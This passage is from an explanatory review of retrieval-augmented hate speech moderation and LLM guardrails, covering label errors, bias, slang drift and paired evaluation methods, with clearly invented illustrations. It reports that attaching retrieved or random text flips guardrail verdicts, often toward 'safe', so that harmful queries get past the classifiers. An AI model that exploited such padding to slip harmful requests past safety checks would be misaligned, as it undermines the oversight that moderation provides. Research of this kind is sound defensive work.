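Retrieving more relevant passages doesn't eliminate these flips either. When She and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with random ones from Wikipedia, flips on the harmful queries became less common for three models and more common for the other two. Random text contains no useful information about the query, so the flips that occurred with it must come from the presence of extra text. Replacing BM25 with Contriever, which searches by embedding, lowered the flip rate of all five models, but many flips remained.

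The guardrails also judged chatbot answers instead of queries. Eight language models wrote 54,179 answers, and the guardrails judged each one twice, with and without the passages attached to the user's query. Adding the passages flipped 8.4% of judgments on average. Stability on queries was a poor guide to stability on answers, since gpt-oss-20B was the second most stable guardrail on queries but the least stable on answers, with a flip rate of about 15%.

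The shift towards "safe" was much weaker on answers. She and colleagues labelled 200 of the flips by hand and found that 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe" and 63.5% were negative. For Llama Guard 3, only a third of the 30 sampled flips on answers to harmful queries were negative, so retrieval may have helped it there, though the sample is small.

These results only partly apply to hate speech moderation. One of the 16 safety categories combines hate with harassment, discrimination and violence, and the paper's averages cover all the categories. The passages were also a poor match for the task because they were retrieved to help a chatbot answer the query, not to help judge whether the query was harmful. A policy passage or a note explaining slang should be more useful.

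The prompt format probably made the models less stable too. The passages were part of the user's message, which the models were told to judge. Because that message was mostly encyclopedia text, a model could understandably answer "safe" and miss the unsafe request inside it. A moderation prompt normally marks the post and the notes as separate. Some flips may also reflect a general sensitivity to wording, like the one Palla and colleagues found when they changed only the style and punctuation of a policy.

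### Context that makes models flag more

In another experiment, short, accurate context made every model more likely to flag comments. Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025), in *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, collected 4,500 Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian comments on 15 YouTube and TikTok videos. They wrote a short description of each video and who appeared in it, then tested four models with and without the descriptions. Each arrow runs from the result without the description to the result with it.

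| Model | Toxic comments missed (of 2,300) | Harmless comments flagged (of 2,200) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 811 → 480 | 332 → 467 |
| GPT-4.1 | 962 → 708 | 86 → 105 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 912 → 494 | 199 → 303 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,112 → 860 | 83 → 165 |

All four models missed far fewer toxic comments but raised more false alarms. The tradeoff was good for GPT-4.1, which caught 254 more toxic comments and raised 19 more false alarms. It was worse for Claude 3 Opus, whose false alarms doubled. These are net figures, so the number of individual decisions that changed was probably higher.

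Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic wrote the descriptions by hand and labelled the comments themselves, knowing what the videos showed, so the labels already took account of the kind of information the descriptions supplied. Retrieved text usually lacks this advantage. "Toxic" also covers any insult, not just hate speech, and all four models are now old.

Still, the experiment shows that harmless context does not always make models more lenient. A description of the video identifies whom a comment is about, which can reveal an insult, while a Wikipedia passage that merely shares some words with a query gives no information about the writer's intent. The direction of the errors seems to depend on what the added text is and how the model receives it.

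### Early experiments with conversations

Researchers tried using the conversation around a post as context before they tried encyclopedias and generated background. This context seemed ideal, but it often failed to help. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) studied comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. A reply such as "Great argument!" could be praise or sarcasm, depending on the comment before it.

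In one study, two groups of people labeled the same 250 comments. One group saw the previous comment and the discussion title, and the other saw neither. The labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%). With context, nine became toxic and four became harmless. The researchers then trained and tested several classifiers on a larger set of comments and found no significant gain from adding the previous comment.

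Pavlopoulos and colleagues think that too few comments depended on context for the classifiers to learn how to use it. If context changes the label of only one comment in 20, using it perfectly would correct at most about 5% of decisions. The tests were also too small to detect a modest gain. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled with context were toxic, which left about 30 for each test. When the team joined the previous comment to the new one, the chance that Perspective scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one rose from 79.3% to 81.9%. That difference could be real or noise.

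Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, ran the relabelling experiment described earlier, in which people called fewer tweets abusive once they could see the conversation. They also trained classifiers on both sets of labels. BERT's macro-F1 was 0.893 on single tweets and about 0.76 on tweets with their conversations.

The labels in this experiment changed along with the input, so this drop can't show that context can hurt a classifier, though later papers often cite it as evidence of that. Without the conversation, people tended to label any tweet with a swear word as abusive. The correlation between swearing and the abusive label was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it, since many of the tweets turned out to be friends joking. A classifier can score well on the labels made without context largely by spotting swear words, but that works much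 less well on the labels made with context. To isolate the effect of context, Menini and colleagues would have needed to take a classifier that read only the tweet and score it against the labels made with context.

More recent results are better. Brook and Markov cite two studies of added context. In the first, from 2022, adding earlier replies raised F1 by six points for identifying the target of hate in Facebook comments. In the second, from 2023, adding headlines and earlier comments raised F1 by two points for detecting hate and by six for naming its type. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, treat the importance of conversation for judging toxicity as firmly established. They built their dataset from short chains of Reddit replies, typically about five comments long, so that annotators could judge each comment in context. But most systems still judge comments in isolation,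 according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026).

### Why accurate text might mislead a classifier

The simplest explanation is dilution, in which a longer text obscures a short post. Brook and Markov's system did worse when it made one embedding of the tweet and the much longer background, which fits this explanation. But the 158 newly missed tweets came from the version with separate embeddings, where the background can't have obscured the tweet because the tweet's embedding was exactly the same as without context. If context caused those errors, the network must have given the background too much weight.

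The guardrail results are also hard to explain by length alone, since ten passages caused only slightly more flips than one for most models. However, each passage had at least 1,000 characters, much more than a typical one-sentence query, so one passage may already have been enough to outweigh the query.

A classifier may also judge by association, reacting to a hateful subject instead of to what the post says about it. This fits the groyper tweet well, and it fits the sensitivity to group names that Cheremetiev and colleagues found in their classifier. But the evidence consists of examples that researchers explained afterwards. A direct test would add the same background to posts that praise the groypers and posts that condemn them, and check whether it raised the hate scores of both.

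Reassurance is the opposite effect, in which calm, factual prose makes the whole input seem harmless. She and colleagues measured a shift towards "safe" and suggest two possible causes, neither of which they tested. The models may associate informational text with safe content, or a more complicated input may make them uncertain, so they answer "safe" by default. Comparing encyclopedia passages with equally long passages of angry but harmless prose would help separate the two explanations.

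A calm context also makes people less likely to judge a comment toxic, often with good reason. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), when seeing the conversation changed annotators' labels, the change was mainly from toxic to non-toxic, because the surrounding comments were mostly neutral or positive. A friendly conversation is evidence of what the writer meant, but a model may wrongly treat an encyclopedia passage attached by a search engine as the same kind of evidence.

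A pull towards "safe" isn't always harmful, either. Schouten and colleagues note that language models tend to label too much text toxic, so a slight pull the other way could bring some of them closer to the right balance. A platform can get the same effect more predictably by raising its threshold for flagging posts.

### Do the obvious remedies work?

More reasoning helped slightly. She and her colleagues switched gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort, which makes it write out more intermediate steps before answering. The flip rate fell by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 points on answers. Negative flips also became a smaller share of the flips on queries, but the model still let through more harmful queries with the passages than without them. The smaller gpt-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may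 reason more efficiently, but every post would still require extra computation.

She and colleagues also added a prompt warning the model that the message might contain retrieved passages, with an instruction to ignore them. This lowered the flip rate for three of the five models on queries and for all five on answers. On queries, however, negative flips made up a larger share of the remaining flips for four of the five models.

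That instruction wouldn't suit most of the moderation systems described earlier, because a model that ignores the retrieved text gains nothing from it. These systems need a narrower instruction, such as to use the notes to interpret the post but judge only what the post's writer says. The prompt for the suitcase post includes a weaker version of this, a warning that the notes "may not apply". The results from She and colleagues give some reason to doubt that wording alone would be enough.

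Keeping the post and the context separate is the most promising change for classifiers that take embeddings as input, though the results are mixed. In Brook and Markov's tests, this worked slightly better than joining them, on both tweets and memes. In Menini and colleagues' experiments, BERT also did better when the tweet and the conversation were marked as two segments, but another type of network did better when they were joined. Separation didn't prevent the 345 new errors on the tweets in Brook and Markov's tests. Brook and Markov suggest that future models could learn how much weight to give the context for each post, but they haven't tested this.

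A system could also leave out the context when a post's meaning is easy to see, as FAID does. That might have prevented the error on "Yes kill all Christians", which is clear without background. It probably wouldn't have helped with the groyper tweet, because a sorter would send a post with an unfamiliar name in it for more context.

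## What happens when the retrieved material is itself wrong or biased?

A classifier that follows retrieved examples will also follow wrong ones. Chen and colleagues measured this effect in Class-RAG, Meta's classifier for image prompts, by swapping every label in its retrieval library and removing the explanations. The classifier then classified 99.5% of the safe prompts as unsafe, but only 12.3% of the unsafe prompts as safe.

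| True label | Called safe | Called unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (8,184 prompts) | 39 | 8,145 |
| Unsafe (9,076 prompts) | 1,115 | 7,961 |

The classifier made three errors on the same prompts with the correct library. With the reversed library, it flagged 93% of them, so it mostly switched to flagging everything instead of reversing its decisions.

Chen and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the safety training of Llama 3, the underlying model. They think it had memorised what unsafe content looks like, so a "safe" label on a similar example couldn't override its training. This is plausible, but the classifier had also trained on 61,128 prompts from the same dataset and could have learned to recognise unsafe content there. The missing explanations may also have contributed, which can't be ruled out because no run used correct labels without explanations.

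Whatever the cause, an example wrongly labelled "unsafe" would do more damage in this system than one wrongly labelled "safe". Staff would also find it easier to add a ban than to lift one. To stop Class-RAG flagging a reclaimed slur, for example, they would have to add "safe" examples, which it follows poorly.

A platform wants its classifier to follow the library closely so that a new example can change decisions within hours. But the classifier can't distinguish a correction from a mistake, so a wrong label takes effect just as quickly. Ordinary faults affect a much smaller share of the entries than the extreme case in which every label is wrong.

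### How many wrong labels are too many?

Some earlier studies found that models did almost as well when researchers shuffled the labels on examples. However, *Learn to Select* (2025) reports that correct labels matter substantially for Qwen2.5-7B. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama 3.1 8B eight random examples from ETHOS, a hate speech dataset. Correctly labelled examples barely changed accuracy, from 66.4% with no examples to 66.8%, but reversed labels lowered it to 53.7%.

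Kang, Son and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of mislabeled retrieved examples most directly, in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*. They built a library of 9,000 tweets from a dataset of hate speech against immigrants and women, and reversed the labels of a random share of them. For each new tweet, the model received the ten examples with the most similar embeddings. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 tweets.

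| Wrong labels in the library | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 71.4% |
| 10% | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| 20% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 30% | 65.9% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 55.8% |

A system that always answered "not hateful" would probably score 57.3%, a figure that recurs in several of the study's other runs. Once 40% of the labels were wrong, the retrieval system did no better than that. Another search method, which returned mostly harmless examples, made Llama 2 less sensitive to wrong labels, but the model's accuracy with this method was only 59.5% even with a clean library.

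Both models date from 2023. A stronger model may detect more of the errors, but it could also reproduce a consistent error more closely. Krishna Kumar cites earlier work in which very large models learned to follow reversed labels and smaller ones could not.

Random errors are also the milder case, because correct neighbours can outnumber them. If all ten retrieved examples should have the same label and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that six or more are wrong is about one in 7,000. At a 40% error rate, it is one in six. Mistral's three-point loss at 10% suggests that models don't simply follow the majority label, but a few scattered errors shouldn't make a library unusable.

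Labeling errors in real data tend to cluster, because moderators who don't know a phrase will mislabel most of the posts that contain it. When a new post uses that phrase, the system will retrieve those posts together. A library with few errors overall can therefore be almost entirely wrong on one subject. This is most likely with implicit hate, where annotators miss references and disagree most often.

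### One wrong label, many wrong decisions

An invented example shows how much a single entry can matter. Suppose a library of 10,000 entries has only one with the phrase "suitcase families":

> Suitcase families at the market again. Must be Saturday.

The moderator who reviewed it didn't know the slang and labelled it "not hateful". In one week, 400 new posts use the phrase. Of these, 300 mock immigrants, and the other 100 are news reports or complaints from immigrants about the name. Because the phrase is rare, BM25 ranks the mislabelled entry first for all 400. The results might look like this:

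| The entry | Hateful posts caught (of 300) | Harmless posts flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the library | 180 | 10 |
| Labelled "not hateful" | 90 | 5 |
| Labelled "hateful" | 240 | 25 |

The wrong label halves the number of hateful posts caught, even though 99.99% of the library is correct. Correcting the label helps a lot but also increases false alarms, so staff should also add a harmless post that contains the same phrase.

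An ordinary quality check would probably miss this entry. If staff reviewed 200 entries at random, they would have a 2% chance of seeing it. They could instead sample the log of retrievals. If the system handled 10,000 posts that week and retrieved five entries for each, the log would contain 50,000 retrievals, including 400 of the bad entry. A random sample of 200 retrievals would have an 80% chance of including it.

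The error spreads if the system saves its own decisions as new examples. The 210 hateful posts it missed would enter the library labeled "not hateful", and they would keep that label even after the original entry was corrected.

### Old decisions under a new policy

A policy change can make a correct label wrong. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* tested what happens when the definitions in a prompt change but the retrieved examples keep their old labels, using political texts rather than hate speech. In one of the datasets, reports of political violence in Pakistan, the researchers swapped the definitions of "assassination" and "terrorism" and gave the model 20 similar past reports. The table gives weighted F1, measured against whichever definitions were in the prompt.

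| Definitions | Labels on the examples | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| New | Old | 0.370 | 0.392 |
| New | New | 0.739 | 0.793 |

When the 20 example reports kept their old labels, both models largely ignored the new definitions. Relabelling those reports restored most of the lost performance. The larger model was no better than the smaller one at following the written definitions over the example labels.

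Correct definitions also did little to offset wrong examples. With swapped labels on the examples and no definitions in the prompt, Mistral scored 0.407 against the original labels. Adding the original definitions raised that only to 0.455. A platform therefore can't count on the policy text in a prompt to make up for mislabeled examples.

On two of the study's three tasks, a simple vote among the retrieved examples' labels recovered 74% to 93% of what Mistral gained from retrieval. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the labels, and that errors in them do most of the harm.

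Swapping two category names is more unusual than a typical policy revision, which moves a boundary or adds an exemption. The models had also learned the ordinary meaning of "terrorism", which conflicted with the new definition. The drop may therefore be smaller in real content moderation, but the remedy should be the same. When Lu and colleagues relabelled a fifth of their cases to match a revised policy, recall hardly changed.

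### Disputed labels and changing meanings

Some labels can't be corrected because people disagree about which label is right. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the 300 posts with reclaimed slurs that Chance and Chang later used to test moderation models. Six to nine members of the targeted community labelled the posts for each slur. Their agreement, measured by alpha (on the same scale as kappa), was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for an anti-gay slur and 0.06 for the n-word.

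A library that stores one label per post hides disagreement among annotators. A post that three of five annotators considered reclaimed looks the same as one on which all five agreed. Storing how the annotators voted would let the system give disputed examples less weight or send similar posts to a moderator. The annotators were few and came mainly from AI research networks, so the exact figures may not hold for other users.

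Meanings also change after staff have labelled a post. Chance and colleagues describe how the anti-gay slur was acceptable in mainstream American culture in the early 2000s but became unacceptable in the mid-2010s. The b-word became so ordinary that it now appears in restaurant names. Moderation decisions from ten years ago could be poor examples for either word.

Retrieved notes on slang can quickly become outdated. If the people mocked as "suitcase families" adopted the name for their football club, the note that defines it as a mocking name would be out of date, and the system might start flagging match reports. There seems to be no published measurement of how much such outdated entries reduce a hate speech system's accuracy.

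### Reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and dialect

Existing moderation systems often misjudge reclaimed slurs, so their past decisions make poor examples. Chance and Chang found that agreement between eight language-model systems and the community's majority label ranged from slightly below chance to a kappa of 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every system did worse than chance. WildGuard, a guardrail model designed for chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed use and almost every derogatory one. If a platform filled its library with WildGuard's decisions, nearly every example retrieved for a reclaimed slur would be labelled hateful.

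An audit of the streaming platform Twitch found a similar problem, and a worse one for implicit hate. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent messages to private test channels monitored by AutoMod, Twitch's automated filter. They had GPT-4o write harmless messages that used sensitive terms to educate or empower, which Twitch's rules allow. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

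At its strictest setting, Twitch's AutoMod caught only 6% of the hateful tweets from Latent Hatred. When Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the group names with slurs, it caught all of them. AutoMod isn't known to use retrieval, but its log would be a poor source of examples because it would record most uses of a sensitive word as violations and 94% of that implicit hate as acceptable. Twitch is also testing a feature that learns from moderators' past actions, but the researchers did not examine that feature.

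Counter-speech, which quotes hate in order to condemn it, is another weak point. Melis and colleagues found that models made the most errors on this part of HateCheck, with sentences such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" Retrieval could increase these errors because counter-speech shares most of its words with the attack it quotes. Unless the library also contains counter-speech, the closest matches will probably be hateful posts.

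Dialect bias in the retrieved examples poses a similar risk. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) cites research in which classifiers labelled too many tweets in African American English as offensive. If a library contained tweets with such labels, a harmless post in that dialect could retrieve several of them at once, because the search looks for similar wording. This effect appears to be untested.

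Information about the writer might help a system recognise reclaimed slurs. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to estimate whether a tweet's author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community and combined it with a hate speech model. On Italian and Spanish tweets, the combined model performed about as well as a standard BERT classifier. A platform using this method would also have to guess which of its users are LGBTQ+, which is hard to justify for so little gain.

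### Bias that enters through the search

The selection of posts in a library can be skewed even if every label is correct. If most of the stored posts that mention a group are hateful, the system will retrieve mostly hateful examples for a harmless post about that group.

Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much mentioning a group changes search results. They took 100 short texts and added each of 21 terms for race, sexual orientation, gender or age, making 2,100 variants. For each variant, the system retrieved four comments from a library of about 140,000, each labelled toxic or not. For 28.5% of the variants, the number of toxic comments retrieved differed from the number for the original text. Terms for race caused 47% of these changes, and terms for sexual orientation 29%.

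Three small models then judged whether each text was positive, negative or neutral. Adding the term changed the answer in 18% to 33% of cases, depending on the model. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main source of the bias, but they didn't run the models without retrieval, so the models may have reacted to the terms themselves. The share caused by race also depends on how many of the 21 terms were about race.

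*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured more directly how gender and political bias in retrieved passages affected the answers of four open models. Bias in the answers rose roughly in proportion to bias in the passages. If hate speech classification works the same way, any skew in the library, however small, would skew decisions to some degree. The study also used this relationship to choose combinations of passages whose biases should cancel out, and the answers were less biased than with ordinary retrieval.

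### Keeping the library accurate

Most of these faults are easier to fix if each entry has a record of where it came from. *CatRAG* (2026), a system for reducing bias in language models, uses a library with documented sources, near-duplicates removed and toxic text screened out. A moderation library needs toxic examples, so only the first two measures carry over. The record for the slang note might look like this:

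> Entry: "Suitcase families" is a mocking name for recent immigrants.
>
> Source: a local moderator, March 2026, with links to three posts
>
> Policy version: 14
>
> Review by: September 2026
>
> Retrieved last week: 400 times

An entry's policy version lets staff find every decision made under a rule that has since changed, and its source lets them trace copies of a bad decision. The entry expires on its review date, which should come sooner for slang than for a policy definition. An expired entry should go to a reviewer, because deleting it automatically could leave a coded post with no match.

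New entries need a second check before the system uses them. Even under Lu and colleagues' 95% standard for new cases, up to 5% of the labels could be wrong. In Kang and colleagues' test, that would probably lower accuracy by one or two points if the errors were random. Checking the most frequently retrieved entries first would help with errors that aren't random. Limiting who can add or edit entries also guards against deliberate tampering.

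Software can do some of the checking. Kang and colleagues trained a small model on 900 tweets with trusted labels to correct the labels of the ten retrieved examples. With Llama 2, this raised accuracy, averaged across the different shares of wrong labels, from 63.7% to 70.2%. A simpler check is to search for identical texts with different labels. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* found 40 such texts in a training set of 4,710 news articles about protests.

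Automatic cleaning can also remove the most valuable entries in a library. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues used software that discards training examples whose labels look unlikely given their embeddings. If most posts containing a slur are hateful, the software may discard a post that reclaims the slur, even when it is correctly labelled harmless. Their classifier's F1 on reclaimed uses was 0.81 in Italian, 0.52 in Spanish and 0.31 in English, but they report no run without the filter, so its effect is unknown. It would be safer to have a person review suspicious entries, preferably someone from the community concerned.

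Before each edit goes live, staff should rerun a fixed set of posts with known labels. The set should include reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and pairs of posts that differ only in the group they name, as in Oliveira and colleagues' test. It should also cover groups that the edit didn't mention, for the same reason as with edits to a written policy. If the results get worse, staff can restore the previous version of the library.

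## How can a platform test whether retrieval helps on its own posts?

Published gains come from other platforms' posts, other policies and often older models, so they are a weak guide to how retrieval will perform on a particular platform. The platform can measure the effect by running a model twice on the same labelled posts, with and without retrieved text in the prompt. Both runs should use the same model version and instructions, but staff should set the flagging threshold separately for each, using posts that are not in the test.

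### The paired test

Suppose a platform runs this test on 2,000 posts, with these invented results:

| | Right without retrieval | Wrong without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right with retrieval | 1,540 | 90 |
| Wrong with retrieval | 60 | 310 |

Retrieval corrects 90 errors and causes 60, so accuracy rises from 80.0% to 81.5%. To check whether a gain of 1.5 points could be luck, the platform can use McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, call the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same items. It ignores the 1,850 posts where the two versions agree and uses only the other 150:

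χ² = (corrected − caused)² / (corrected + caused) = 30² / 150 = 6.0

If retrieval had no net effect, each of the 150 posts would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error, and a split at least as uneven as 90 to 60 would occur about 1.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.014). A more cautious version of the test subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives a test statistic of 5.6 and a p of about 0.018. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the cautious version when there are 25 or more disagreements and calculates the exact probability from 50/50 odds when there are fewer.

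Using the same posts for both versions makes the test much more sensitive. If the platform had measured 80.0% on one set of 2,000 posts and 81.5% on a different set, p would be about 0.23, and the gain could easily be due to chance.

Even a paired test can miss a small gain. Card and colleagues estimated that the smallest improvement a test would detect 80% of the time was 1.6 points on one language benchmark with 1,725 items and 1.0 point on another with 1,821. In the invented example, where the two versions disagree on 7.5% of posts, the smallest detectable improvement is about 1.7 points. A real gain of 1.5 points would therefore reach significance only about 70% of the time, and detecting a one-point gain reliably would take about 6,000 posts. Card and colleagues also warn that when a test is too small, the gains that do reach significance tend to be exaggerated.

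Labelling 6,000 posts is expensive, but most of the labels aren't needed. The platform can run both versions silently on live posts and have moderators label only the posts where the decisions differ, without telling them which version flagged the post. Because each decision is yes or no, exactly one version is right on each of these posts, so the labels show the net change in accuracy. They don't measure recall, because nobody labels the hate that both versions miss. Staff should also run the version without retrieval twice, since some models change their answers between identical runs, and those changes shouldn't be attributed to retrieval.

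### When the average hides harm

The platform can also split the 2,000 posts by type. Suppose half are implicit (indirect attacks and harmless posts that resemble them) and half are explicit (posts with openly hostile language, whether or not they attack a protected group).

| Posts | Errors corrected | Errors caused | Change in accuracy | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 90 | 60 | +1.5 points | 6.0 | 0.014 |
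| 1,000 implicit | 70 | 25 | +4.5 points | 21.3 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 explicit | 20 | 35 | −1.5 points | 4.1 | 0.043 |

Retrieval helps a lot on the implicit posts and probably does some harm on the explicit ones, though the evidence of harm is weaker (p = 0.059 on the cautious version of the test). If fewer than a quarter of a platform's posts were implicit, retrieval would lower overall accuracy. The platform could use retrieval only on implicit posts, if it can identify them reliably.

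Staff should choose the groups before they see the results. If they compare 20 groups afterwards, one will probably look significant by chance.

A platform also needs to count missed hate speech and wrongly flagged harmless posts separately, because overall accuracy can hide changes in how often each occurs. In the bachelor's thesis *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on HateCheck with seven definitions of hate speech. Accuracy stayed between 84% and 86%, but the share of harmless sentences flagged ranged from 32% to 47%. On sentences that quote hate speech to reject it, the model was right 3% of the time with the most basic definition and 34% of the time with one based on Reddit's policy.

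### Four controls

Even if the version with retrieval does better than the version without it, the search may not be the cause. Four more runs on the same posts can rule out other explanations.

| Control | What it means if the control does as well as retrieval |
|---|---|
| Random passages from the same library | The gain comes from having more text in the prompt, not from its relevance |
| The same labelled examples for every post | The model needed some examples, but not the most similar ones |
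| The whole policy in the prompt | The model needed the rules, and a search adds nothing |
| A classifier fine-tuned on the library's labelled posts | The labels are at least as useful for training as for retrieval |

The random passages should match the retrieved ones in number and length. This control can give misleading results if the basic prompt is poor. *The Power of Noise* (2024) reported that adding random documents could improve a model's answers to questions. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *The Powerless Noise* and found that the setup had put the prompt without random documents at a disadvantage. The prompt demanded very short answers, and the software cut them off after 15 tokens. Under those conditions, Llama 3 answered 14.6% of questions correctly with only the document that contained the answer, and 68.7% with 12 random documents added. Most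 of its answers without the random documents were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores. With a better prompt and a higher token limit, it scored 87.0% without random documents and 85.4% with them.

A moderation test could go wrong in the same way if the model sometimes wrote an explanation instead of "yes" or "no" and the software counted that as "not hateful". Staff should read a sample of raw outputs from every version before comparing scores.

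Comparing retrieval with one fixed set of examples isn't enough, because the choice of set can change the score considerably. *SMARTER* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 16 random examples of each class from Latent Hatred and had it separate explicit hate, implicit hate and harmless tweets. Its score ranged from 0.58 to 0.67 across three random draws. GPT-5's chat model ranged from 0.29 to 0.51 when naming the type of implicit hate. Retrieval could therefore beat one set by ten points and lose to another. A fair control uses several sets, or the one that scores best on posts kept out of the test.

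*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports several of these comparisons on one collection of texts. The collection combines 12 English datasets, including Latent Hatred, and contains 46,781 texts, some of which express bias against a group. The bias includes job stereotypes as well as hate speech. All the prompts contained a written policy, and some also contained the ten most similar labelled examples.

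| Model | Method | F1 | Harmless texts flagged | Biased texts missed | Milliseconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Policy only | 0.837 | 68.6% | 10.8% | 307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Policy and retrieved examples | 0.875 | 74.6% | 2.1% | 378 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Policy only | 0.834 | 52.7% | 15.3% | 545 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Policy and retrieved examples | 0.888 | 55.7% | 4.6% | 591 |
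| RoBERTa-base | Fine-tuned | 0.920 | 32.8% | 5.0% | 13 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | Fine-tuned | 0.938 | 22.5% | 4.7% | 102 |

Retrieved examples raised F1 and did better than random ones. But both Llama models caught more bias partly because they flagged more texts overall, biased or not. The F1 scores overstate how well the models did because, judging by the error rates, about 74% of the test texts were biased. A system that flagged every text would have had an F1 of about 0.85, higher than either Llama model scored when given only the policy.

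The small fine-tuned models were faster and more accurate than the prompted ones, although the test probably favoured them. Three of the datasets contributed only biased texts, so a model could classify those texts correctly just by learning to recognise a dataset's style. But *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports a similar result. Of four models prompted to detect toxic text, only GPT-4o improved with retrieved examples, and the smaller fine-tuned models still did better.

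### Keeping the test posts out of the library

If the library contains a labelled near-copy of a test post, the model can copy the label. Suppose the library has "Three more suitcase families on our road. Better start learning the new anthem", labelled hateful. The system will classify the original suitcase post correctly, but that is no evidence that it could judge a new joke about suitcase families.

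Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*, found identical posts in 18 of 20 social media datasets. In one widely used set of racist and sexist tweets, about a fifth of the posts were duplicates or near-duplicates of others. When they removed every training post that closely matched a test post, the scores of fine-tuned classifiers changed little on five datasets of offensive language, but F1 fell from 62.6% to 43.0% on one dataset of rumours. Near-duplicates could inflate a retrieval system's score more than a fine-tuned classifier's, because retrieval puts the matching post and its label into the prompt.

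The usual remedy is to remove every library entry whose similarity to a test post is above a cut-off. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026), a study of maths problems, set the cut-off at a cosine similarity of 0.90. The closest remaining match scored 0.898, and the average test question still had a match at about 0.85. A cut-off therefore removes copies but can leave many close variants.

Some related posts don't look alike, so a check for shared wording can miss them. In *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026), such a check removed 29% of the test records, but 30% of those left still came from the same source as a training record. A platform can avoid much of this overlap by keeping all posts from one author, thread or copied template on the same side of the split.

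Reposts are part of real traffic and catching them is useful, so the platform can score the system both with and without near-duplicates. If most of the gain from retrieval disappears without them, a simple program that matches copies might do the same job.

The test posts should also be newer than everything in the library. With a random split, the library can contain slang that appeared after the test posts and moderators' decisions about it, which a live system would never have. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, compared random splits with splits by date. On tweets spanning 33 months, the F1 of a fine-tuned RoBERTa model fell from 83.3% with a random split to 66.3% with a split by date. On tweets spanning ten days, it fell by half a point. A zero-shot model did better on the later tweets of the longer dataset (71.5% against 64.3%),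 so those tweets weren't simply harder.

The size of the drop varies. A Chinese dataset of sexist posts covering eight years showed almost none. A platform can measure its own drop, and see how often the library needs updating, by testing with copies of the library frozen one, three and six months before the test posts begin. Old entries can still be worth keeping. Bokaei and colleagues got steadier results by training on Persian tweets from all ten years of their data than by training on any single year.

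### What happens when hate is rare

Most test sets contain a far higher share of hateful posts than a platform does. Suppose 1% of a platform's 100,000 posts are hateful, which makes 1,000 hateful posts and 99,000 harmless ones.

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 80% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 5% | 4% |
| Hateful posts caught | 700 | 800 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 3,960 |
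| Precision | 12.4% | 16.8% |

Retrieval improves both error rates in this invented case, but five of every six flagged posts are still harmless. For half of the flags to be correct at 80% recall, the system could flag only about 0.8% of harmless posts. Removing posts automatically based on these results would be a bad idea, with or without retrieval.

A random sample of 2,000 posts from this platform would contain only about 20 hateful ones, too few to measure recall. The platform should add more hateful posts to the test set, measure recall and the false alarm rate separately, and then recalculate precision using the real share of hateful posts. Sampling the extra posts from every range of the existing classifier's scores is better than taking only the posts it flags, because those leave out the hate it misses. The platform would then weight the results to match normal traffic.

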